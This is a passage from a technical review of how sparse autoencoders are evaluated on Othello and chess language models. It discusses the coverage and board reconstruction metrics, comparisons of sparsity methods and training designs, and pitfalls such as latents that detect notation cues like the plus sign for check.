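That comparison is weak evidence because mean squared error depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation would quadruple the error of an equally good reconstruction. Explained variance would have corrected for this, but Girit and Rezaei did not report it.

Girit and Rezaei also found about a hundred latents in layer 4 that were active only when the next move fell in one or two small areas of the board. For one of them, the next move was in a particular area near the bottom 90% of the time. They suggested that good strategy was part of the explanation, but this is doubtful because the model was trained on random games. The latent may instead respond to positions where most of the legal moves are in that area. Many other latents remained unexplained, and Girit and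 Rezaei did not count how many squares could be read from the SAE.

Robert Aizi made that count early in 2024. He trained a new Othello-GPT with the same design but on only 640,000 games, and it predicted illegal moves 5% of the time. Linear probes at layer 6 misclassified 10% of squares. His SAE had 1,024 latents and used an L1 penalty. About 122 latents were active on an average position, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained.

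Each of the 64 squares can be empty, "mine" or "yours", which gives 192 board state properties. Each property is a yes-or-no fact about a position that code can check. Aizi measured how well a latent detects a property with the AUROC, the probability that the latent is more active on a random position where the property holds than on a random one where it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. He counted a property as found if at least one latent scored above 0.9. The probes passed this test for every property except the 12 belonging to the four central squares. He set those 12 aside, and the SAE found nine of the remaining 180.

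All nine were empty squares. The best latent for the owner of a disc scored 0.86, and it detected a disc in a corner, where discs can never change colour. Outside the corners, the best score was 0.83. The SAE had therefore found only properties that are easy to compute from the list of moves. When Aizi repeated the training with ten random seeds, the SAEs again did best near the centre and in the corners.

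After readers suggested changes, he tried earlier layers and gave the encoder its own weights instead of reusing the decoder's. The count rose to 33. Some of the remaining latents were interpretable in other ways. One responded when five neighbouring squares in a line all held white discs, and less strongly when the five squares alongside them did.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reached a more favourable conclusion at about the same time. They used a smaller Othello model with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and trained dictionaries on what each part of a layer adds to the activations instead of on the running total. They report that dictionary learning found all the types of feature that probes had found. This is compatible with Aizi's result, because a few latents for a few squares are enough to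 show that a type is present.

### Comparing ways to enforce sparsity

Andrew Quaisley then used Aizi's model and scoring method to test whether the L1 penalty was to blame. Quaisley trained SAEs on layer 3 with several penalties and activation functions and counted the properties for which at least one latent had an AUROC above 0.9.

| Method | Properties found | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
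| No sparsity penalty | 1 | not reported |
| Penalty on (sum of activations)² / (sum of squared activations) | 21 | 7.7% |
| Penalty on all but the k largest activations | 28 | 12.3% |
| L1 penalty | 29 | not reported |
| TopK | 34 | 13.2% |
| Smoothed L0 penalty | 38 | 7.9% |
| Number of latents chosen separately for each input | 43 | 18.5% |
| Leaky TopK | 45 | 13.2% |

The smoothed L0 penalty replaces the step from 0 to 1 in the count of active latents with a gradual curve. It is the closest of these methods in purpose to p-annealing, because it penalizes strong activations only a little more than moderate ones. Leaky TopK reduces the activations outside the k largest instead of setting them to zero. This prevented dead latents (latents that are never active), while 15% of the latents in the best ordinary TopK SAE were dead.

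The SAE with the worst reconstruction in the table found 43 board properties and the one with the best found 21, so reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how many properties an SAE found.

Small differences in the count may mean little. Quaisley's SAE with an L1 penalty found 29 properties and Aizi's similar SAE found 33, a gap as large as those between several rows of the table. Quaisley also chose settings partly by intuition and counted properties only for SAEs that already looked promising on sparsity and reconstruction. The increase from 29 to 45 is larger, but Quaisley did not regard it as strong evidence for replacing L1.

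### SAEs and probes across the layers

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained their own Othello-GPT on Li and colleagues' random games and compared SAEs with linear probes at every layer. Their paper, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, cites the experiments by Girit and Rezaei, Aizi and Quaisley. At each layer they trained SAEs with ten random seeds. From each SAE they took the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for some state of a square, then counted how often each square appeared. In layer 1 these were mostly corner and edge squares. In layers 2 and 4 the central squares, whose discs change colour often, became more prominent. The accuracy of the linear probes rose with depth.

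They conclude that SAEs give more distinct and structured features than probes, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the maps for the two methods measure different things. The probe maps show how many neurons in each layer have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe for "mine", while the SAE maps show how well latents detect the state of a square. The SAE maps also include only a fixed number of the best latents, so they can't show how many properties the SAEs missed.

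Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which can no longer change colour. Latents with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4. One latent in layer 2 scored 0.95 for a corner and 0.91 for the next square along the edge, falling gradually to 0.85 five squares from the corner. A latent that only detects a disc in the corner would be expected to produce this pattern, because under their definition an edge disc becomes stable when it is next to another stable disc. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these latents may represent corners or edges instead of stability. The results also varied between seeds.

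### Why the reports differ

The choice of layer strongly affects what SAEs find. Aizi's SAEs found up to 30 properties at layer 3, compared with nine in his original test at layer 6. He had also changed the encoder, but judged that this made only a small difference. The board latents found by He and colleagues were also mainly in the middle layers of their model. Probes, however, become more accurate until almost the last layer. This may be because later layers represent legal moves more strongly than individual squares, so that the board is still readable but makes up less of the activation that an SAE has to reconstruct. Reports also number layers differently, so layer 4 in Girit and Rezaei, who count from 0, corresponds to layer 5 in Du and colleagues, who count from 1.

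Which latents count depends on the AUROC threshold. A latent that is active on half of the positions where a property holds, and on no others, has an AUROC of 0.75. Du and colleagues would count it, but Aizi would not. The latent for a line of white discs behaves this way. When fully active, it correctly indicates a white disc on each of five squares, but it misses most positions where only one of those squares has a white disc. An AUROC above 0.9 can also overstate how useful a latent is when a property is rare. If a property holds in 50 of 1,000 positions, and a latent is active on 45 of those and 95 of the others, its AUROC is 0.9, but only 32% of its activations are correct and its F1 score is 0.47.

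The choice of labels can make a perfect latent look poor. For example, a latent might be active exactly when a certain square holds a disc that is "mine", but be tested as a detector of a black disc there. If the square is empty half the time and otherwise equally likely to hold any combination of colour and owner, the latent has an AUROC of only 0.67 and an F1 of 0.5. Aizi avoided this problem by labelling discs "mine" and "yours", as did Du and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues used only positions where white was about to move, so that "mine" always meant white.

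The results also depend on which properties are scored. The nine properties that Aizi first found with his SAE were all empty squares, which Karvonen and colleagues did not score. If he had used a list like theirs with the same threshold, he would have found none.

Model quality and the amount of training also varied. Aizi trained his SAE with four passes over about 5 million positions, while Karvonen and colleagues used 300 million tokens and at least four times as many latents. One reader thought Aizi's SAEs were substantially undertrained. His weak Othello-GPT is a less likely cause of the low count, because another team informally reported very similar results at layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original model. None of these experiments varied all the factors one at a time, so they cannot show how much each contributed, or how often a property was missing because the SAE failed to find it.

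## Two scores for game models, coverage and board reconstruction

Aizi and Quaisley counted the board properties that had a matching latent. Their count left out properties whose best latent fell just short of the cutoff, and properties that only a group of latents could identify. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the count with two scores that run from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how well single latents detect single properties, and board reconstruction measures how much of the board a researcher can rebuild from all the latents together.

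### Board state properties

Karvonen and colleagues scored two classes of board state properties, the yes-or-no facts about a position that code can check.

The first class of properties covers which piece is on which square. Chess has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 of them, and Othello, with two kinds of disc, has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128.

The second class covers chess strategy. Karvonen and colleagues chose these properties from their own knowledge of the game and from earlier research on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Twelve of them describe the whole board:

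- whether the player to move is in check, or could give check with the next move
- whether that player still has a queen, still has both bishops, or can capture the opponent's queen
- whether that player may still castle at all, on the king's side, or on the queen's side
- whether that player has a fork, which is an attack on several major pieces at once
- whether there is a pin, meaning that a piece cannot move without exposing its own king
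- whether an en passant capture is available (a special pawn capture that is legal for one move only)
- whether two pieces of the same type can reach the same square, so that the written move needs an extra character

Another 128 properties record, for each of the 64 squares, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player to move can legally move there. Castling rights and en passant depend on earlier moves as well as the current board, but a program can track them by replaying the game. A pin detector only has to detect that a pin exists, whichever pieces and squares it involves. Othello has no strategy class because its model learned from random games.

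### Turning a latent into a detector

A property is either true or false, but a latent's activation can be any positive number, so the researcher has to decide how strong an activation counts as "on". For a latent with activation f(x) and a threshold t, the detector is

φ_t(x) = 1 if f(x) > t × f_max, and 0 otherwise

where f_max is the latent's highest recorded activation. If f_max is 10 and t is 0.2, the latent counts as on above 2. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the work, Karvonen explains that they took f_max from 256,000 tokens and tried ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

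The post shows how the threshold affects one chess latent, number 172. When this latent is active at all, there is a white knight on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop on g4 79% of the time. When its activation is above 20% of its maximum, the knight is always there, and above 50%, the bishop is there 98% of the time. Raising the threshold makes the latent a more reliable sign of both pieces, but the latent then counts as on in fewer positions.

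### Coverage

Coverage takes each property in turn, finds the latent whose detector has the highest F1 score for it, and averages these best scores. For a set of properties G,

coverage = (1 / |G|) × sum over each property g in G of (the highest F1 score of any latent for g)

where |G| is the number of properties. In their slides, Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with best scores of 0.99 for a white pawn on b6, 0.83 for a white pawn on b7 and 0.23 for a black queen on h7. If those were the only three properties, coverage would be 0.68. A score of 1 would mean that every property had a latent that detected it perfectly.

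The published formula chooses the best threshold separately for each property, but the accompanying text describes applying each threshold to all the properties together and reporting the best coverage. Cao and colleagues also define the score with a shared threshold. Suppose the best F1 scores for two properties are 0.9 and 0.5 at t = 0, and 0.7 and 0.8 at t = 0.2. Coverage is then 0.75 with a shared threshold (the better of the two averages) and 0.85 with separate thresholds. In practice the best shared threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

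### Board reconstruction

Board reconstruction doesn't require any latent to find every case of a property. It has three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find every property that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95, and label the latent with those properties. A latent may get several labels or none.
2. On a separate set of 1,000 games, predict that a property is present whenever at least one latent with that label is on. Otherwise, predict that it is absent.
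3. Compare each predicted board with the real one, calculate its F1 score, and average over all boards.

As with coverage, the researcher repeats the calculation at every threshold and reports the best result. The paper's formula would allow a different threshold for each board, but choosing the best one would require already knowing the real position. The post describes a single threshold for all boards.

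Karvonen says the idea came partly from studies of chess experts, who are good at remembering realistic positions but not random arrangements of pieces. Experts seem to store familiar groups of pieces, and a network might do the same. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" would be a poor detector of the knight, because it misses every position where the knight is on f3 without the pawn on e4. But whenever the latent is active, both pieces are there, so it is still useful for rebuilding the board. At a threshold of 50%, latent 172 would get labels for both the knight and the bishop.

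### One property scored both ways

Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions, and three latents respond to it. Latent A is active in 80 positions, 60 of which have the knight on f3. Latent B is active in 30 positions and latent C in 40 others, all with the knight on f3.

| Detector | Times on | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
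| B | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B or C | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Coverage uses latent A, which has the best F1 of any single latent, so this property adds 0.67 to the sum. Board reconstruction discards A because its precision is below 0.95. It combines B and C, which together find 70 of the 100 knights with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.82.

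The example simplifies the second score by following one property across many positions. Karvonen and colleagues instead calculate F1 for each board, over all the properties that might be true of it, and then average the boards. Cao and colleagues pool every square of every board into one calculation, which gives more weight to boards with more pieces. Suppose the latents find all 20 pieces on one board but only one of four on another, with no false positives. The boards have F1 scores of 1 and 0.4, which average 0.70. When the boards are pooled, the latents have found 21 of 24 pieces, and F1 is 0.93.

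Karvonen describes the 95% cutoff as arbitrary, and changing it can raise or lower F1 in the example. Lowering it to 75% would admit latent A along with its 20 false positives. F1 would rise from 0.82 to 0.91 if A detects all 30 knights that B and C miss, but fall to 0.74 if A detects only knights that B and C have already found.

Even a strict cutoff does not guarantee a precise reconstruction, because the errors of different latents can add up. Suppose ten latents are all on in the same 95 positions with a knight, and each is also on in five positions without one, which are different for each latent. Each latent has a precision of 0.95, but together they make 95 correct predictions and 50 false ones, so their joint precision is 0.66. The score on the second set of games would reflect this, since it depends on the combined prediction.

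### Which tokens and squares count

Karvonen and colleagues read activations only at the period after each move number (as in "12."), which is the token just before White's move. Partway through a move, there is no clear board to compare with. After the "f" in "Nf3", for example, the knight has left its old square but the text does not yet give its new one. Linear probes had also found little information about the board at some characters.

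Reading only on White's turns also means that "mine" is always White and "yours" is always Black. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that activated for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. They suggest that it detects an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank. On White's turns alone, it is a detector of a black knight on e7. However, neither score can show whether a latent means something else at the tokens they leave out.

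They also don't score empty squares. At least half of a chess board is always empty, so including those squares would let an SAE score well without locating many pieces. Cao and colleagues point out that for Othello, the scoring suite still divides the sum by 192, the number of properties including those for empty squares. Only 128 can contribute, so coverage cannot exceed 0.67. Cao and colleagues kept this divisor to make their results comparable with earlier ones. If Karvonen and colleagues calculated theirs the same way, their best Othello coverage of 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78 over the properties that count.

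In chess, Karvonen and colleagues also ignore any piece on its starting square. Early in a game, few pieces have moved, so a token's position in the text is enough to predict most of the board. A latent that is active only during the first few moves would detect a white rook on a1 with very high precision, without representing anything about the rook.

They tested this rule on an SAE trained on the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its board reconstruction score was 0.52 with pieces on their starting squares included and 0.01 without them. Leaving out both these pieces and the empty squares lowered a linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the rules removed the easy points without making the task much harder for a good detector. The rules also don't give credit for some real knowledge, such as knowing at move 30 that a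 rook has never left a1, which requires following the game.

Under this rule, some chess properties have no examples. A pawn cannot stand on the first or last rank, and a pawn on its side's second rank has never moved, so at least 48 of the 768 properties are impossible or always ignored. If the average counts them as zeros, chess coverage cannot exceed 0.94.

### What raises each score

Coverage favours an SAE with a separate latent for each property on the list. Karvonen treats coverage as a proxy for monosemanticity (each latent having one meaning), but he cautions that nobody knows what the highest achievable score should be. If the network stores common groups of pieces as single features, an SAE that reproduces those features will have low coverage, and a less accurate SAE that splits the groups into single pieces will score higher.

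Board reconstruction accepts both kinds of latent and measures how much of the board they represent together. A good detector that falls short of the precision cutoff adds nothing to the score. If every property had one latent with a precision and recall of 0.9, and no threshold made any latent more precise, coverage would be 0.9 and board reconstruction would be 0. Similarly, the best latent for the property "could give check" has an F1 of 0.54, but few latents are precise enough to help with reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that a good SAE method should score well on both measures.

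A wider dictionary can raise coverage without being better in any other way. Coverage uses only the best latent for each property, so adding latents to an SAE can raise the score but never lower it, as long as the existing latents stay the same. Because only one latent counts for each property, an SAE with 4,096 latents scored on 768 properties has at least 3,328 latents that don't affect coverage.

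Extra latents can also help board reconstruction by detecting more groups of pieces precisely. In the extreme case, an SAE could give each position its own latent, which would make every latent perfectly precise on the first set of games. Most of those latents would be useless on the second set, because few positions after the opening occur again. As a further safeguard, Cao and colleagues require a latent to be tested on at least 10 positions before it can receive a label.

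Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on both measures than SAEs with 4,096, although L0 and loss recovered hardly distinguished them. They had expected wider SAEs to be better and took the result as a sign that their scores detect real improvements. They may be right, but the wider SAEs also had twice as many candidate latents for every property. Comparisons between training methods are safer when the dictionaries have the same width.

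The SAEs being compared should also have similar numbers of active latents (L0). Cao and colleagues found that eight SAE designs with their default settings had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so they compared versions with values between 184 and 260. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the designs had similar chess scores at an L0 of 150 or less, but Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse above that. According to the paper, 150 active latents is already a large number for a layer with only 512 dimensions.

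A latent can also get credit for detecting a property when it only detects something that tends to accompany it. One reader of Karvonen's post asked whether latent 172 detects a chess opening rather than the knight and bishop. The second set of games would not settle this, because the same openings are common in both sets. Ignoring unmoved pieces doesn't settle it either, because a knight on f3 has moved. However, the score of 0.01 at the first layer suggests that simple cues in the text are not enough to place the pieces.

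For the strategy properties, such cues can be enough. Some of these properties are true so often that a latent can score well on them without carrying any information. If a property holds in a share q of positions, a latent that is always on has a precision of q, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2q / (1 + q). This F1 is 0.18 for a property that holds in 10% of positions and 0.89 for one that holds in 80%. Once q reaches 0.95, this latent is also precise enough to be used in board reconstruction.

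Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a chess model with random weights to find out how much of a score comes from cues like these. For "still has a queen", board reconstruction reached 0.95 on the random model and 0.97 on the trained one. For "could give check", the best latent scored 0.52 on the random model and 0.54 on the trained one. They attribute high scores on the random model to links with the move number and to patterns in the notation, such as the special symbol for castling. A strategy score therefore means little until one roughly subtracts the same method's score on an untrained network.

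## What the chess and Othello comparison found

Karvonen and colleagues trained and publicly released more than 500 SAEs for each game. The main comparison uses activations taken after the sixth of the model's eight layers, where linear probes had already recovered the board state accurately. Each SAE had either 4,096 or 8,192 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens.

The comparison covered four training methods: a standard SAE and a Gated SAE, each with and without p-annealing. Within each method, the starting value of λ ranged from 0.02 to 2.0 to produce SAEs with different numbers of active latents. The learning rate and batch size stayed the same. If 500 SAEs were divided evenly, each combination of method and width had about 60. Training each SAE took less than a day on a single GPU, and scoring it took less than five minutes.

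### How much of the board the SAEs recovered

The table gives the best scores for piece and disc placement.

| | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

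Each SAE score is the highest that any SAE reached, so the coverage and board reconstruction scores in a row may come from different SAEs.

Board reconstruction was much higher than coverage in both games. If 95% of the predicted chess pieces were correct, an F1 of 0.85 would mean that the latents together located about 77% of the pieces that had left their starting squares. In Othello, the same precision and an F1 of 0.95 would mean that they located 95% of the discs. Most of the board could therefore be read from the latents together, but usually not from a single latent for each piece. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between reconstruction and coverage in chess to the many latents that precisely detect a group of pieces.

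The scores on random weights show how well an SAE can do without a learned representation of the board. The chess scores are very low. The Othello coverage is higher, at 0.27, but frequency alone could explain it. About 47% of squares held a disc in the positions that Li and colleagues used, so a given square was "mine" about 23.5% of the time. A latent that was always on would have an F1 of 0.38 for that property. The average over all 192 properties would be 0.25, counting the properties for empty squares as zero.

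The comparison with the probe also depends on that divisor. It would cap Othello coverage at 0.67, but the probe scores 0.99, so either the SAE scores do not use that divisor or the probe's score was calculated differently. If the probe's score was calculated differently, the SAE's comparable score is about 0.78, and the gap to the probe is 0.21 instead of 0.47. Board reconstruction has no fixed divisor, so it does not have this problem.

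*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* includes a comparison Karvonen made after submission. He scored the sixth-layer neurons without an SAE, treating each neuron as a latent. He reports that the neurons did surprisingly well on Othello coverage and board reconstruction, although the SAEs reconstructed the board better. So some of the board could already be read from single neurons. A comparison with a random network can't show this, because that network's neurons have learned nothing, so the gap between the first two rows of the table overstates what the SAE contributes.

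Karvonen also reused the settings of one good SAE from layer 6 at every other layer. The amount of board information changed from layer to layer in much the same way for SAEs, neurons and linear probes, which he takes as a sign that the scores measure something real. However, the settings did not suit layer 3 of the chess model, where fewer than 100 latents were ever active and the SAE scored very poorly.

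### Two sets of chess scores

The paper's main table gives 0.48 for chess coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction, but an appendix table that lists piece placement alongside the strategy properties gives 0.41 and 0.67. Both tables report the best SAE on the same layer of the same model. The difference in board reconstruction is large. At 95% precision, a score of 0.85 would mean locating 77% of the moved pieces, while a score of 0.67 would mean locating only about half.

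The tables agree on the other scores they share. In both, the probe scores 0.98, and the SAE on random weights scores 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for board reconstruction. A change in the scoring rules is therefore an unlikely cause of the difference. Dividing coverage by a larger number of properties would have lowered the random model's score too, from 0.11 to about 0.09. Including pieces on their starting squares in only one table would probably have raised the random model's board reconstruction there well above 0.01, as it did for the SAE on the chess model's first layer.

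More likely, the tables summarise different groups of SAEs. The upload history of Karvonen's account (adamkarvonen) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists an archive of SAEs from the trained chess model on 25 May 2024, a version marked "v2" on 26 May, and another upload under the original name on 27 May. One table may come from an earlier batch or include only some of the training methods. The upload history doesn't confirm either explanation.

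Karvonen's post doesn't settle which figure is correct, because it repeats the 0.85 from the main table and also quotes strategy scores from the appendix. The researchers present 0.85 as their result, but it is safer to treat the best chess reconstruction score as somewhere between 0.67 and 0.85. Either value is far above the random model's.

### Comparing the four training methods

p-annealing improved on the plain L1 penalty. According to Karvonen and colleagues, standard SAEs with p-annealing consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty, both on the usual scores and on coverage. Gated SAEs, with or without p-annealing, also beat the standard L1 version on the usual scores. For a similar number of active latents, they preserved more of the model's ability to predict the next token.

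The ranking of p-annealing against Gated SAEs is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues write that standard SAEs trained with p-annealing had coverage comparable to that of Gated SAEs, and that Gated SAEs recovered more loss in chess. But they also write that p-annealing performs similarly to the Gated design on the usual metrics and clearly better on the new ones. Karvonen likewise writes in a post that SAEs trained with p-annealing typically had the best coverage. These statements would be compatible if standard SAEs with p-annealing only matched Gated SAEs and the improvement came mainly from the Gated-Annealed version. Karvonen and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about Gated-Annealed SAEs in the paper.

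The results are shown as scatter plots with one point for each SAE. The paper's text gives no average score or margin for any of the four methods and mentions no repeated seeds or error bars. The range of λ values partly compensates for this, because if dozens of SAEs trained with one method all lie above those trained with another at similar L0, one lucky run cannot be the reason. This supports the researchers' finding that p-annealing consistently beats L1, but it is weaker evidence for close comparisons, such as p-annealing against Gated SAEs. All the SAEs for a game also come from a single trained network, so even a clear difference might not hold for another chess model.

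The design of the comparison leaves some causes tangled together:

- The standard L1 loss uses the unsquared reconstruction error and the Gated loss the squared one, so a difference between these two methods could come from the error term as well as from the gate.
- None of the four methods keeps p at a constant low value. The comparison therefore supports ending with a low p, but it does not test how much the gradual schedule adds. The researchers' case for the schedule rests on their early experiments with low p.
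- They used only one schedule for lowering p. Another might do better or worse.

Training a Gated SAE takes 50% more computation than training a standard SAE with p-annealing. The standard SAE could train on about 450 million tokens with the computation that a Gated SAE needs for 300 million. The comparison trained both designs on the same number of tokens, so the scores do not reflect this advantage. A researcher with enough computation might still choose the Gated SAE because its loss recovered is higher.

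The 2024 ranking predates most current designs and leaves out TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen added TopK to the plots in his post, and *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, later provided a common set of tests for comparing SAE designs on language models. In 2024, p-annealing improved an ordinary SAE enough to roughly match a strong competing design, with little extra compute. The game results cannot show whether p-annealing is still competitive.

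### Where the old and new scores agree

A plot of loss recovered against L0 usually has a bend, or elbow. Allowing a few more active latents restores much of the model's predictive ability up to this point, but adds little beyond it. Karvonen and colleagues found that coverage and board reconstruction were both highest near the elbow. When they inspected latents by hand, they also found the most coherent interpretations in SAEs from this region.

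If 20 pieces have left their starting squares, an SAE with five active latents can represent them all only by using latents for groups of pieces. At the other extreme, an SAE with hundreds of active latents may spread each piece over many of them, and latents that are often active are less likely to be precise. Researchers who choose λ at the elbow are therefore likely to avoid the worst SAEs, at least on these two games.

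The usual scores were less helpful for choosing a width, because they did not reflect the wider SAEs' advantage in coverage and board reconstruction. On a plot of coverage against L0, the two widths of standard SAE formed parallel lines, so the advantage in coverage held across a range of sparsity levels.

A simple example shows how such an improvement could leave the older scores almost unchanged. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent that is active whenever a white knight or a white bishop stands on f3, and that each piece is there in 50 positions. Half of the latent's activations are correct for the knight and half for the bishop, so its F1 is 0.67 for each piece. A wider SAE might have a separate latent for each piece, both with an F1 of 1. The two pieces can't be on f3 at once, so exactly one of these latents is active in each of the 100 positions, and L0 does not change. If the two latents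 have similar directions, the reconstruction improves only a little, and loss recovered may barely change.

One could separate such a real improvement from the effect of having more candidate latents by measuring how much the extra latents raise scores on the random model, which has no learned board to find. Karvonen and colleagues report only the best score for each random model and don't break scores down by width.

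### The strategy properties

Some latents in the chess SAEs detect relations between pieces, wherever the pieces are. Karvonen and colleagues show one that is active when a rook threatens a queen. Another responds to moves that block a diagonal check and leave the blocking piece pinned. Many other latents track uninteresting details of the text, such as the presence of particular tokens.

The appendix lists the best SAEs' scores on each strategy property. In the table below, "trained" and "random" describe the chess model whose activations the SAE took as input. The probe scores come from the trained model.

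| Property | Probe F1 | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Board reconstruction, trained | Board reconstruction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Can capture queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
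| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous move | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Still has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| May castle at all | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| May castle on the king's side | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| May castle on the queen's side | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
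| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Legal destination squares | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

A high score can mean little here, because the random model also scores high. The best latent for "still has a queen" scores 0.96 on the trained model and 0.93 on the random model. For castling, a linear probe on the random model reaches 0.89, better than the best single latent on the trained model.

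A low coverage score can be more informative than a high one if it is further above the random model's score. Coverage of forks is 0.38 on the trained chess model and 0.07 on the random model, so training made a real difference. Coverage of pins is similar on the trained model, at 0.33, but the random model reaches 0.25. Board reconstruction shows less difference between forks and pins, since both score low on the trained model and zero on the random one.

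The SAEs came close to the probe on some properties where the probe itself scored poorly. For "can capture queen", the probe's F1 is 0.66 and the SAEs' board reconstruction score reaches 0.62. The probe scores below 0.95 on this property and on five others: "could give check", fork, pin, ambiguous move and legal destination squares. Karvonen and colleagues take these low scores as a sign that the chess model does not represent the properties linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all.

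Averages over the strategy class hide these differences. Threatened squares and legal destinations make up 128 of the 140 properties, so they dominate any average that counts each property once. Using the coverage scores in the table, that average is about 0.67 for the trained model and 0.52 for the random one, a difference of 0.15, compared with 0.37 for piece placement in the main results. Strategy coverage therefore leaves much less room to distinguish better training methods, which makes piece placement the more useful test.

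The most convincing success is probably detecting when an en passant capture is available. The game transcript doesn't mark this, so a detector has to recognize both that the opponent's last move was a two-square pawn advance and that the pawn landed beside one of the player's own pawns. The opportunity is rare and lasts for one move, which makes it hard to predict from frequency or the stage of the game. A single latent scores 0.90 on the trained model, while the best latent on the random model scores only 0.06.

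### Check and the plus sign

The score for check is perfect, but chess notation marks check with a plus sign, which a latent could detect without representing an attack on the king. In "Nd4+ 26." the plus sign is only four characters before the period, where the researchers read the activations.

Kutasov and Steinberg investigated this in a five-day student project and warn that their code may contain bugs. They studied a chess SAE with 4,096 latents, about 3,900 of which were ever active. They first sorted the characters of 100 games into seven categories, such as periods and the letters that name pieces. Almost half of the latents were associated with just one category, so much of this dictionary reflects the format of the text.

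Kutasov and Steinberg then examined 30 latents that were perfect detectors of check according to Karvonen and colleagues' scores. Many of these latents were active only in check but missed many cases of it. When they deleted the plus sign that marks check and left the move unchanged, the 30 latents almost never became active. The board position was the same, so the latents were mostly detecting the sign.

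The random model's scores did not reveal this. Its best latent for check scores 0.13, and a linear probe on it scores 0, even though the answer is written in the text a few characters earlier. A network with random weights does not reliably carry a particular character forward to a later token in a form that a probe can read. A network can learn to do this in training, and the result then looks like knowledge of the board. A low score on the random model therefore rules out some simple explanations but not all of them.

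The check latents affect what the model predicts. When Kutasov and Steinberg set all 30 latents to 30% of their maximum activation, the model became more likely to begin its move with "K", for the king, whether or not the player was in check. Lowering the activations had the opposite effect. The intervention also raised the probability of some characters that cannot appear at that point in a move, so the latents probably have other effects.

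The chess model can detect check without the plus sign that marks it. Given a game cut off just before a plus sign, it predicted the sign about 97% of the time. When the sign was deleted, the share of its moves that were legal fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. The deletion itself may have caused part of that drop, since a missing sign normally means there is no check. But Kutasov and Steinberg expected a larger drop if the model had ignored the check, so it apparently still had some information about the attack on its king, even though the 30 latents were inactive.

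## What a missed board property does and does not show

In the chess comparison, linear probes could read almost every piece from the model's activations, but many pieces had no latent that detected them well. This has several possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same property. The SAE may have failed to isolate a feature that the network has for the piece. The network may instead store larger patterns, from which a probe can work out where the piece is. There may be too many pieces on the board for a sparse code to give each one its own latent. Or the network may represent the property in a way that no single direction captures. Only the first explanation is clearly a failure of the SAE.

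### Too many pieces for a sparse code

After 30 moves, an Othello board holds 34 discs, the four it started with and one for each move. That makes 34 disc-placement properties true at once, so an SAE with an L0 of 20 cannot give each its own active latent. If each active latent correctly identified a different disc, the SAE would locate 20 of the 34, for an F1 of 0.74 on that board. The SAE can represent all 34 only if some latents stand for several discs.

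Suppose an SAE divides the 64 squares into 32 pairs and has eight latents for each pair. Four cover the combinations of owners when both squares hold discs, and four cover the cases where only one does. That takes 256 latents out of a dictionary of 4,096. If the 34 discs are scattered at random, about 25 pairs contain at least one, so L0 falls from 34 to about 25.

This SAE has three latents that detect the property "square A is mine". If A's partner is equally often "mine", "yours" and empty, each latent detects a third of the cases, with no false positives. The best single latent then has a recall of one-third and an F1 of 0.5, so the property adds only 0.5 to the coverage sum, half the maximum. Board reconstruction combines all three latents and finds every case, so it does not penalise this code.

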